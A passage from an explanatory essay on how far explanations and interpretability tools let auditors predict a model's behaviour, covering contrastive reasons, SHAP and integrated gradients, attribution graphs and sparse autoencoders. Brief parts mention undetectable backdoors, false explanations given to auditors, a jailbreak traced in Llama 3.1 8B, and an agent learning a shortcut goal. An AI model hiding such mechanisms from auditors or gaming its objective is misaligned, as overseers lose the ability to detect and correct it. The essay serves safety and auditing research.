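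Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with the contrastive reasons {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. No number belongs to all three, so the answer needs at least two members. The set {2, 4} works, because 2 belongs to the first two sets and 4 to the last two. But {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} also work, even though the researchers prove that every model has only one minimal global sufficient reason. There are several answers here because the three sets can't be a complete list. If changing 1 and 2 together alters the output, then changing 1 first and 2 second must alter it at one of the two steps. So either {1} or {2} is a contrastive reason by itself, for the original input or for the intermediate one. A complete list would contain such single-member sets, and if these were {2} and {4}, the only smallest answer would be {2, 4}.

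The minimal global sufficient reason therefore consists of exactly the input features that can change the output by themselves for at least one input. These are income and debt under Rule A and all four of the lender's features under Rule B, so the auditor could use a complete collection of contrastive reasons to tell the two rules apart. The collection wouldn't fully identify the rule, since a bank that required income to exceed debt by 30 instead of 20 would also have income and debt as its global sufficient reason. A complete collection is also hard to obtain, because a model with only 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion possible inputs.

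If the auditor has the model itself, a computer can search for these sets directly. Bassan and colleagues work out how hard this search is for three types of model.

| Model | Smallest local sufficient reason | Smallest global sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

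A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which is usually manageable. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are even harder.

Global explanations are harder to compute than local ones for linear classifiers, but easier for decision trees and neural networks. With a linear classifier, a computer can explain one decision by working out how much each input feature contributes and keeping the largest contributions, but a global reason has to hold for every input. Global explanations are easier for decision trees and neural networks because there is only one minimal global sufficient reason. The computer can start with all the input features and try dropping them one by one, and it will reach the same set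 in any order.

A single decision can have a very large number of local sufficient reasons. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions, and an applicant meets all of them. Any 10 conditions form a smallest sufficient reason for the approval, so there are 184,756 such reasons. The global sufficient reason is the full set of 20 conditions.

### How many queries an audit needs

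An auditor often wants to know only one thing about a model, such as whether it ever uses a particular input feature. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study how much explanations help answer such questions. In their setup, an auditor sends inputs to a company, receives the output and an explanation for each, and must decide whether changing one input feature alone ever changes the output.

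Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If 1% of such pairs receive different outputs, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. How much an explanation reduces this number depends on its type and on the model.

For a linear classifier, one counterfactual explanation is enough to find the relative weights of the features, if it is the closest input with a different output. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the change in the input is proportional to the model's weights, and a feature that stays the same has a weight of zero. For our refused applicant on a reviewed file, the closest counterfactual under Rule A is 2.5 more income and 2.5 less debt. The fee doesn't change, so an auditor who knows that the classifier is linear can conclude that the fee never affects its decisions.

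Rule B shows how much that knowledge matters. If the data codes a reviewed file as 1 and an unreviewed file as 0, the closest counterfactual for this applicant changes only the review status. An auditor who wrongly assumed that the classifier was linear would correctly conclude that review matters, but incorrectly conclude that the fee never does.

A truthful anchor may not help the auditor at all, because it can lie entirely on the far side of the input from the boundary, where it gives no new information about the boundary's location. More typical anchors did help in experiments. On one census dataset, they more than halved the number of queries needed to estimate a linear classifier's weights to a given accuracy.

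For decision trees, the company can explain each output by giving the path of questions that led to it. In the worst case, the auditor must explore the entire tree, so the number of queries grows with the tree's size. But when Yadav and colleagues checked whether a 1,030-node tree for predicting credit defaults used the customer's sex, their method needed 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing.

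All these savings depend on the company answering truthfully. If it answers every query using a substitute model, no auditor can detect this from the answers, and Yadav and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party hold the real model. A company might instead return correct outputs with false explanations, and checking those explanations can take more queries than they save. By the paper's bound, confirming a single anchor's precision to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,000 samples. An auditor who expects false explanations would do better to ignore the anchors and test random pairs.

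## Why a set of local explanations can miss what the model does elsewhere

An auditor can collect a million correct explanations from the company and still not know how its model will treat the next file. Let f be a model, let x₁, …, xₙ be any number of explained inputs, and let Rᵢ be the region that the explanation of xᵢ describes. Let h be a second model that gives the same output as f inside these regions and the opposite output everywhere else. Any of these explanations that is correct for f is also correct for h, so the auditor can't determine from them which model the company uses.

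SHAP values have no clear region, but a similar argument applies to them. In practice, they are estimates computed from the model's outputs on a finite set of inputs. A model that matches f on those inputs and differs from it everywhere else would get the same values.

The argument fails if the regions cover every possible input, or if the auditor knows something about the model that rules out h. Such knowledge makes it possible to reconstruct a small network from its gradients. Without it, more explanations help only to the extent that they cover new inputs.

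### Varying the review flag

In the lending example, f and h could be Rule A and Rule B, since both fit every explanation that leaves the review flag at "reviewed". A counterfactual search that is allowed to change the flag can reveal Rule B from the refused applicant's file alone, but not from every file. The applicant with an income of 70, a debt of 40 and a fee of 2 gets the loan under both rules, with or without a review, so an auditor who changed only the flag, and only on that file, might conclude that the model doesn't use it.

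### An exception that depends on twenty inputs

The review flag is easy to find because changing one input is enough to reveal it. Suppose the application form also has 20 yes/no boxes, such as whether the applicant is self-employed or has a guarantor. A new rule, Rule C, is the same as Rule A except that it approves the loan, whatever the income and debt, for one combination of answers to these boxes. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations.

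An auditor who changes one or two of the 20 boxes in a file can produce 210 other combinations, 20 by changing one box and 190 by changing two. If the file differs from the exception in three or more boxes, none of these changes reaches the exception, and every explanation based on them is the same as under Rule A. All but 211 of the 1,048,576 possible combinations differ from the exception by that much. A method that instead sets all 20 boxes at random 5,000 times has only about a 0.5% chance of hitting the exception.

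Exact SHAP values would reflect the exception if the background cases included every combination. But because of completeness, the exception changes the sum of a refused applicant's attributions by only about one millionth, and an estimate based on a few thousand combinations would almost certainly miss it.

If the auditor examines 10,000 refused files with random combinations of answers, tries all 210 changes on each, and combines the results, the chance of finding the exception is about 87%. But this takes about 2.1 million queries, twice as many as trying every combination once. With 40 boxes there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and the same procedure has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it.

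### What one attribution reveals about nearby inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues show that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail to describe a model's behaviour even near the input, where local explanations are meant to apply. They treat the problem as a hypothesis test in which an auditor has two hypotheses about how the output changes when one input feature changes slightly, for example that a little more income raises the score or that it lowers it. The auditor sees the attribution for one input and decides whether to reject the first hypothesis.

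Two numbers measure how good the auditor's method is. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are for the worst model that fits the hypothesis. An auditor who tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of ½, and one who always rejects has a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. By the main theorem, every method that uses only a complete and linear attribution satisfies

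specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

so none has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem requires the baseline to include some inputs outside the neighbourhood the auditor is asking about. It also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to contain functions that behave in either way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second condition.

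The proof works by changing the model far from the input until the attribution is the same. In the two models below, the score is an income term minus the debt. The table gives the income term.

| Income | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 48 | 52 |
| 50 (applicant) | 50 | 50 |
| 52 | 52 | 48 |
| 60 (baseline) | 60 | 60 |

Completeness and linearity require an attribution of 50 − 60 = −10 for income in both models. But raising income by 2 increases the applicant's score under Model P and lowers it under Model Q. The gradient at 50 distinguishes the two models because it is +1 for P and −1 for Q. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows the effect of sufficiently small changes. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail at this because they also depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline.

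A guarantee for the worst model may seem too much to ask, so they also calculate how often an attribution has the wrong sign across a very simple family of models. One example is f(x) = ax² − x at the input x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. The slope there is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above ½. If the baseline inputs have an average of 0 and an average square between ½ and 1, the attribution is positive only when a is above some number greater than 2. So when a is between ½ and 2, which happens about 29% of the time, the attribution is negative even though increasing x would raise the output.

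### Eight datasets and a simpler method

The researchers then tested ordinary trained networks. They trained ten on each of five data tables, including one on credit approval, and ten on each of three image collections. They asked whether raising an input feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the correct answers, they changed the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and ran the network on 20 altered copies of the input.

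SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. However, the image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, and people who look at a heatmap usually want to know about a whole object or patch.

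Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model enough times to find out. To learn whether a feature matters near an input, an auditor can try random nearby values and see whether the output changes. This test is provably reliable if the output can't change faster than some known rate, because any large change must then extend over a range of values that random samples will eventually hit. In one example with ten input features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a change of more than 1% in the output at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The same limit on the rate of change wouldn't make SHAP or integrated gradients reliable.

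Direct testing has limits too. The number of runs it needs grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. A limit on the rate of change is also little help with yes/no inputs, such as the boxes in Rule C, because they have no intermediate values.

The theorem is about one attribution for one input. Attributions for many inputs can contain far more information, so the theorem alone doesn't show that an auditor with thousands of them would fail.

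### When an explanation narrows down the possibilities

Whether an explanation reveals anything about other inputs depends heavily on what the auditor already knows. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the models the auditor considers possible, keep those that give the observed output, and then keep only those for which the explanation would also be correct. They call the explanation informative if this last step reduces the set's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can match random labels.

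If the auditor knows that the lender's score is linear, one gradient is enough to recover it. But suppose the score may also contain tiny ripples. Adding 0.001 × sin(5,000 × income) changes the score by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 5. The gradient at one applicant may then reflect only the ripple, and Günther and colleagues prove that it is no longer informative. They prove similar results for gradients and counterfactuals when the model may be any differentiable function, and for SHAP and anchors when it may be any decision tree.

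These results show that gradients become informative if the auditor knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small, and that counterfactuals become informative if the output can't change faster than a known rate. SHAP values and anchors become informative for shallow decision trees. Alternatively, the company could guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a stated neighbourhood of the input.

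Günther and colleagues also say that, without such additions, people can't deduce anything tangible from current local explanations. That is too strong if "tangible" has its ordinary meaning. Suppose a counterfactual changes only the fee and reverses the decision. It rules out every model that ignores the fee, which may be what the auditor wanted to know. Yet the remaining models can match random labels as well as before, so the counterfactual isn't informative by the paper's definition. Without further assumptions, the auditor can't work out how the fee affects other applicants.

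### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

So far we have assumed that the explanations are correct. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask how many decisions an auditor needs to check this. The auditor receives a random sample of inputs, which they can't choose, along with the model's output and an explanation for each. Each explanation consists of a region and a simple rule. A group of rejected job applicants who pool their letters would be in this position.

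Suppose we call an explanation bad if its rule is wrong for at least 10% of the inputs in its region. The auditor wants to estimate the share of bad explanations. To check one explanation, the auditor needs other people's inputs from the same region, so the difficulty depends mainly on the probability λ that a random input lands in the smallest region.

The lower bound comes from two kinds of model that are hard to tell apart. Suppose the auditor wants to estimate the share of bad explanations to within one percentage point, and allows a 1% relative error in the 10% threshold. In the paper's construction, about 50% of explanations are bad for one kind of model and about 54% for the other. But 23 or fewer decisions from a region have exactly the same probabilities in both cases, so the auditor gets evidence about which kind of model it is only when at least 24 decisions fall in one region.

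Using the constants in the proof, we can calculate that if λ is one in a million, any auditing method can fail at least a third of the time with up to

1 / (2,592 × 0.01 × λ^0.92) ≈ 12,800 decisions.

If λ is one in a trillion, this rises to about 4.2 billion.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe a method that is guaranteed to work with enough data. It divides the sample in two and uses the second part to check the explanations in the first. With λ at one in a million and the same tolerances, the guarantee requires about 180 trillion decisions for a 95% chance of success. The bounds of 12,800 and 180 trillion are too far apart to show how many decisions a particular audit would need. But both grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, which supports the conclusion that small regions are the main obstacle.

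The region that an explanation covers can be tiny even for a simple model. In one example, the inputs lie on three spheres with the same centre and almost the same radius, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and another on the other two. A point on the outer sphere is explained by a linear rule that applies inside a ball. If the ball is large, the rule is wrong at least a sixth of the time, because the spheres curve too much for a flat boundary to separate them. Otherwise, the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of input features. With 20 features, this is less than one input in a billion.

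Anchors do better on tables with few columns because the method searches for large regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think an auditor could check anchors on such tables. But passing the audit would only show that the explanations are correct for inputs like those in the sample.

### Searching for a cue nobody has named

When students noticed that the wolf and husky classifier might be using snow, they were looking at pictures of wolves in snow. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when people don't know what to look for.

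In one study, researchers trained image classifiers on data in which a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) appeared only in pictures of one class. Adding the cue to a picture from another class changed the answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time in the models they called spurious, and less than 10% of the time in the normal models.

The researchers then compared heatmaps from four attribution methods, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. On hand X-rays that contained the tag, the spurious model's heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag, so someone who suspected the tag could find some confirmation. But heatmaps from the normal model, which didn't rely on the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same comparison, so the risk of a false alarm was considerable. None of the methods reliably revealed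 the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

A heatmap can't highlight the tag on X-rays that don't have it. The two models' heatmaps for these X-rays had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 under three of the methods and 0.75 under the fourth, and the lower scores show that the models' explanations did differ. But an auditor normally has only one model, and so has no normal heatmap to compare with the suspicious one.

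In a separate study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people not warned about possible cues, the median rating of the spurious model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations reduced people's confidence but didn't lead them to reject the model. Among those who were warned, only people using TCAV, a method that measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user specifies, gave it a median rating of 2.

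Later in 2022, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* challenged the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues and proposing a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task. The grouped heatmaps described earlier also show that explanations can reveal a cue nobody suspected, in that case the padding around aeroplane pictures. But the padding was present in many of the explained pictures.

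### Do real models behave like this?

The elementary argument shows that explanations alone can't rule out a model like h, which reverses its output just outside every explained region, but not that anyone is likely to train one. Results from the ordinary networks trained on the eight datasets partly support the objection that nobody would, since gradients and LIME were often useful on tabular data. But SHAP and integrated gradients can do badly even when nobody designed the model to defeat them, as they did in the same experiments. The experiments also covered only small changes to one feature, so success there is weak evidence about rare conditions far from the data.

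The objection is also weaker if someone has a reason to hide the exception. Companies can manipulate explanations, and in theory a developer can plant a backdoor (a secret trigger that changes the model's output) that no practical test would detect.

A more specific reply is that training favours simple rules. If so, a model is unlikely to acquire Rule C by accident, because nothing in the data would reward an exception for one combination of 20 answers that never occurs. This makes it more reasonable to generalize from explanations, and it fits the finding that explanations become informative when the model is simple. But those theorems require a definite limit on complexity, such as a maximum depth for a decision tree, and a tendency towards simplicity doesn't provide one.

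A model that prefers simple rules may also learn one we don't want. "Look for the hospital tag" is simpler than judging the age of a hand from its bones, and the classifiers learned it readily. For the agent trained to collect coins, "go to the end of the level" was at least as simple as the intended goal. A preference for simple rules can make shortcuts like these more likely, even though it makes strange exceptions less likely.

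Finally, a suspicious auditor can go beyond the files the bank provides by changing the review flag, pasting a tag onto an X-ray, or requesting explanations of inputs chosen to separate two hypotheses. This largely solves the problem when the auditor has a short list of hypotheses and can run the model freely. Such an auditor could even find Rule C, because trying every combination of 20 boxes on an application that Rule A would refuse takes about 17 minutes at 1,000 queries a second.

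With 40 boxes, the same search would take about 35 years, and a language model's prompts allow far more combinations, so the auditor needs a way to choose which conditions to test. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more than decisions and explanations, possibly including access to the model's parameters and training data. With the parameters, an auditor could examine the computation behind an output and look for conditions that none of the explained inputs met.

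## Circuits traced on one prompt and claims about the whole model

A model's parameters stay the same whatever file the bank submits, so in principle they fully describe how the model would treat a file the auditor hasn't reviewed, but that description is hard to interpret. Mechanistic interpretability researchers use a network's parameters and internal activity to try to work out how it computes its outputs. One of their main recent tools, the attribution graph, explains a single output on a single prompt. Researchers who look inside a model therefore have to generalize from particular cases, just like those who study only its inputs and outputs.

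### Internal features as units

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, and layers called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) process the information at each token. An MLP's neurons would be the natural units to trace, but a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers usually explain this by superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them.

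Researchers train a second network on the model's internal activity to find units that are easier to interpret. One such network, a sparse autoencoder, rebuilds the N numbers that describe the activity at one layer from more than N patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these patterns match a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a rhyming sound, and researchers use them as internal features.

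The AI company Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe it, each internal feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimizes

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ × (a penalty on active internal features),

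where y_ℓ is the true MLP output at layer ℓ and ŷ_ℓ is the transcoder's reconstruction. A larger λ favours fewer active internal features at the cost of a less accurate reconstruction. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million internal features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token.

### Building an attribution graph

1. Replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder. The result is called the replacement model.
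2. Fit the replacement model to one prompt. Add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, as "error nodes", and hold the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt.
3. Compute how strongly each active internal feature influences each later one and the output.
4. Prune the graph to the parts that matter most for the output.
5. Label the remaining internal features and group those that play a similar role.
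6. Check the result by changing internal features in the original model.

The second step is needed because the replacement model is a rough copy. For a small research model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The second step makes the two match exactly on the chosen prompt, but only by adding the difference back in. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

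In the third step, the influence of an internal feature s on a later one t is

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t},

where a_s is the activity of s on this prompt and w_{s→t} is the strength of the connection. Suppose t receives input from two internal features, one with an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5, the other with an activity of 2 and a connection of −0.4. Their influences are 1.5 and −0.8, so t receives 0.7 in total. On a prompt where the first is inactive, its influence is zero however strong the connection.

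The auditor has the model's parameters, but a graph traced on a reviewed file includes only the connections that carried activity on that prompt. The graph would therefore omit any internal feature that becomes active only on unreviewed files, along with its effects.

The full graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections. To prune it, the researchers scale the influences on each node so that their sizes add up to 1 and put them in a matrix A. They then compute A + A² + A³ + …, which adds up the influence along paths of every length, and keep the nodes with the most total influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour.

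### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

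The graph contained both routes. Internal features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features, together with a group that promotes naming a capital, promoted the word "Austin". A direct connection also ran from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group reduced the activity of the Texas group but hardly affected the group that promotes naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the capital-naming group led to completions that were not capitals. When the researchers took features for California from a matching prompt about Oakland and activated them in place of the Texas group, the model answered "Sacramento".

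The swap is strong evidence, because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect Sacramento. Other parts of the check are weaker because the procedure holds some of the model's activity fixed, which makes certain effects on other internal features agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output.

### Success on about a quarter of prompts

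Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify precisely. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The researchers call their examples "existence proofs", meaning that a mechanism operates in a certain context. They suspect similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they cannot guarantee it.

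Some of the failures follow directly from the method. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the letter "B" to features that respond to the label of the correct option. It did not explain how the model chose that option, because the choice depended on attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added an explanation of attention patterns to the graphs.

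A graph also shows only active internal features, although an answer may depend on a feature being inactive. Some of Haiku's internal features promote saying it cannot answer, and familiar names suppress them. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". As with the lender's review flag, this depended on someone thinking of the right comparison.

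The most worrying failure for safety involved a disguised request for software that steals passwords. Haiku refused it, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the transcoder reconstructs such a prompt badly because the prompt is so unlike typical text. If so, attribution graphs tend to lose detail on out-of-distribution inputs, where safety researchers most need it.

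Failing to find a dangerous mechanism is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains such a mechanism, and a 25% chance that tracing would reveal it if it did. After finding nothing, the auditor should lower the 10% estimate only to about 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly conclude that finding no such mechanism with their present methods should change one's mind only very modestly.

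### Comparing graphs from many prompts

One way to generalize is to trace many prompts and look for what recurs. In May 2025 Anthropic released *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* along with software that lets anyone produce graphs for popular models with public weights. But labelling and grouping internal features by hand takes too long to do for thousands of graphs.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a language model to do this work. The model reads descriptions of the internal features and sorts the features into groups. On 100 two-step questions about capitals, like the one about Dallas, the model found a group for the intermediate step in 97. This suggests that the Dallas case is not a fluke, although finding a group with the right label is weaker evidence than a successful swap. They also annotated 1,000 graphs for completions of Wikipedia text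 and had a language model flag the ones worth a person's attention.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups a model's internal features by what activates them and what they affect, then generates and scores descriptions of each group. It found groups responsible for a jailbreak that got Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful advice, and changing these groups' activity changed the model's behaviour.

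Comparing graphs is hard because one concept may correspond to different internal features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Two graphs may therefore look different even when the model does much the same thing, so counting shared features gives only a lower bound on how far a mechanism generalizes.

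*Circuit-Diff* (2026) keeps the fact constant and varies its wording. It scores every internal feature on each wording, discards those that push in opposite directions on different wordings, and combines the remaining scores with a power mean,

M = ((1/m) Σ_p Φ(p)^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Φ(p) is the score on wording p and m is the number of wordings. Suppose one internal feature scores 4 on both of two wordings and another scores 8 on one and 0 on the other. With ρ = ½ their combined scores are 4 and 2, so the one that recurs ranks higher. With ρ = 2 they are 4 and about 5.7, so the one with a single strong effect does. An auditor looking for a rare exception would want the second ranking, but neither can include an internal feature that was inactive on every wording.

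### Reading connections from the weights

The connections themselves do not depend on the prompt, so researchers can also try to read them directly. The basic quantity is the virtual weight between two internal features,

V_st = (the direction in which s writes) · (the direction that t reads),

where s and t share a common channel through the model's layers. If V_st is large and positive, activity in s tends to activate t on any prompt.

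This has worked for addition. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of internal features computes the last digit, 5, while another estimates the size of the sum, and together they give 95. Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. The virtual weights between these features formed a mostly readable diagram. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into one that promotes numbers ending in 5. The diagram is a global explanation for a stated class of inputs, and it was much easier to produce because the researchers could run every input in the class.

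Interference makes the connections between internal features harder to interpret across all text. Millions of internal features share a channel with far fewer dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. For example, if three directions are spaced evenly in a plane, each pair is 120° apart and has an inner product of −½. Each internal feature then appears to suppress the other two, even if they represent unrelated concepts. A connection between two internal features has no effect on the model's behaviour if they are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of an internal feature that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games.

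Their remedy is to weight each connection by how often its two ends are active together:

(E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]) × V_st,

where E is the average over a large collection of text. Many more of the top connections then made sense. But the correction brings back the dependence on observed inputs that the weights were supposed to remove. If s and t are never active together in the collection, the weighted connection is zero, whether it is harmless interference or part of a mechanism for a situation that the collection doesn't contain. An internal feature for unreviewed files would lose all its connections in this way if every file in the collection had been reviewed.

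Ameisen and colleagues also note that virtual weights leave out influences that travel through attention. They add that the weighting handles suppression badly, because two internal features are never active together if one always keeps the other inactive.

### The hope of a complete list

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) described a more ambitious approach. If researchers could list every internal feature of a model, they might be able to show that a behaviour never occurs. A safety claim about every possible input would then become a claim about a finite list of features. A model that understands novels presumably needs a feature for deception, so researchers would have to show that no such feature plays a part in determining what the model does.

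Such an argument needs a complete list. Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the one for Haiku had an error of 21.7%. Ordinary sparse autoencoders also leave part of a model's activity unexplained. Larger transcoders reduce the error but also tend to split concepts more finely. A specific feature may take over part of a more general one, so that the general feature represents something like "American cities except New York and Los Angeles".

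A much smaller average error wouldn't settle the matter either. If a mechanism operates on one input in a million and the list misses it, the average error would rise by less than one millionth, even if the transcoder failed totally on those inputs. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could compute a different function from the model and fail on out-of-distribution inputs.

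The labels on the list would also have to be right. To label an internal feature, a person or a language model reads texts that activate it and writes a description, which then serves as a claim about every other text. Ameisen and colleagues found that some of the labels they had based on ordinary text were wrong, even in arithmetic, where they could check every case. They had thought a feature for "6 + 9" represented any sum ending in 5.

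The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its training text. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which an internal feature for refusing requests, found with chat data, failed to carry over to ordinary web text. They add that changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, or has different effects on similar inputs. They also cite successes, such as sparse autoencoders trained on code that improved a model's performance on examples requiring regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). But a tool can improve performance on one kind of task without providing the complete list that a claim of "never" requires.

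In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The test involved only one concept, of obvious importance to safety, so the result is a bad sign for a plan that would need a complete list of such concepts.

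The 2026 work on attribution graphs has more limited aims, such as describing graphs automatically and finding what recurs when a prompt is reworded. Lindsey and colleagues call their approach a stepping stone and doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term way to understand models. The tools can still support narrower claims, and researchers have used them to find goals planted in a model.

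### Should research start from the parts or the whole?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the project itself is flawed. They regard a large AI model as a complex system, like the weather or a brain, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce patterns that no single part displays. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracing molecules. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture what they do, the model could presumably have been far smaller. Any explanation short enough to read must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to omit the edge cases, where many of the risks are.

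Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. One study found that heatmaps for image classifiers barely changed when researchers set some of the classifiers' layers to random values. In another, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did a single task, and the parts they had identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should receive fewer resources. They prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken those patterns.

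Lindsey and colleagues had defended the opposite approach, starting from the parts, two months earlier. They agree about the complexity, which they call their most consistent finding, and they accept that simpler methods work well for testing a hypothesis about a model. But they expect coming up with the hypothesis to become the harder step as models grow more capable, and starting from the parts can turn up mechanisms nobody would have guessed. When it works, they say, the main mechanisms in a graph can become apparent within ten minutes and the overall picture within an hour or two, although checking takes longer. They say many of their findings surprised them, but this is their own impression, since they didn't write down their expectations beforehand.

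"Roughly nonexistent" seems too harsh. The two-step explanation of the Dallas answer was easy to guess, but another graph showed that Lindsey and colleagues had first guessed wrong about how the model writes rhymes. They had expected it to choose a rhyming word only at the end of a line, but internal features for candidate words such as "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The argument from compression is much stronger against a complete account of a model than against a search for one suspicious mechanism, which doesn't require summarizing the rest. It also counts against the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. A pattern for honesty, found by comparing honest and dishonest examples, is a very short summary of what the model does, so it too may fail in unusual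 cases.

Later work combines the two approaches. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in a model's internal activity, much as representation engineering does. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two small open models and built attribution graphs that explain the probe's score instead of the next token. Across prompts, these graphs shared a core of internal features but otherwise differed.

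For each prompt, the researchers also built an ordinary graph of the next token and compared it with the probe's graph. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the internal features that appeared only in the graph for a toxicity probe lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token on any prompt. Removing those that appeared only in the ordinary graph changed the next token on every prompt but left the score at 101.8. The two effects were less separate for truthfulness, where removing the internal features found only in the probe's graph changed the next token on 25% of prompts.

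A graph of an output can therefore omit a concept that the model represents but that doesn't affect the next word. A probe may detect that concept, but Palit and colleagues needed labelled examples of toxic text to train theirs. An auditor would likewise need examples of reviewed and unreviewed files, so they would already have to suspect that the difference mattered.

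## Tests of whether internals predict behaviour on new inputs

A lender that follows Rule A and one that follows Rule B make the same decision on every reviewed file, but they may process those files differently inside. Researchers could train hundreds of lenders on the same reviewed files, find out which rule each follows, and look for an internal sign that separates the two groups. They could then check the bank's model for that sign. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with strings of brackets in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*

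### Bracket strings that fit two rules

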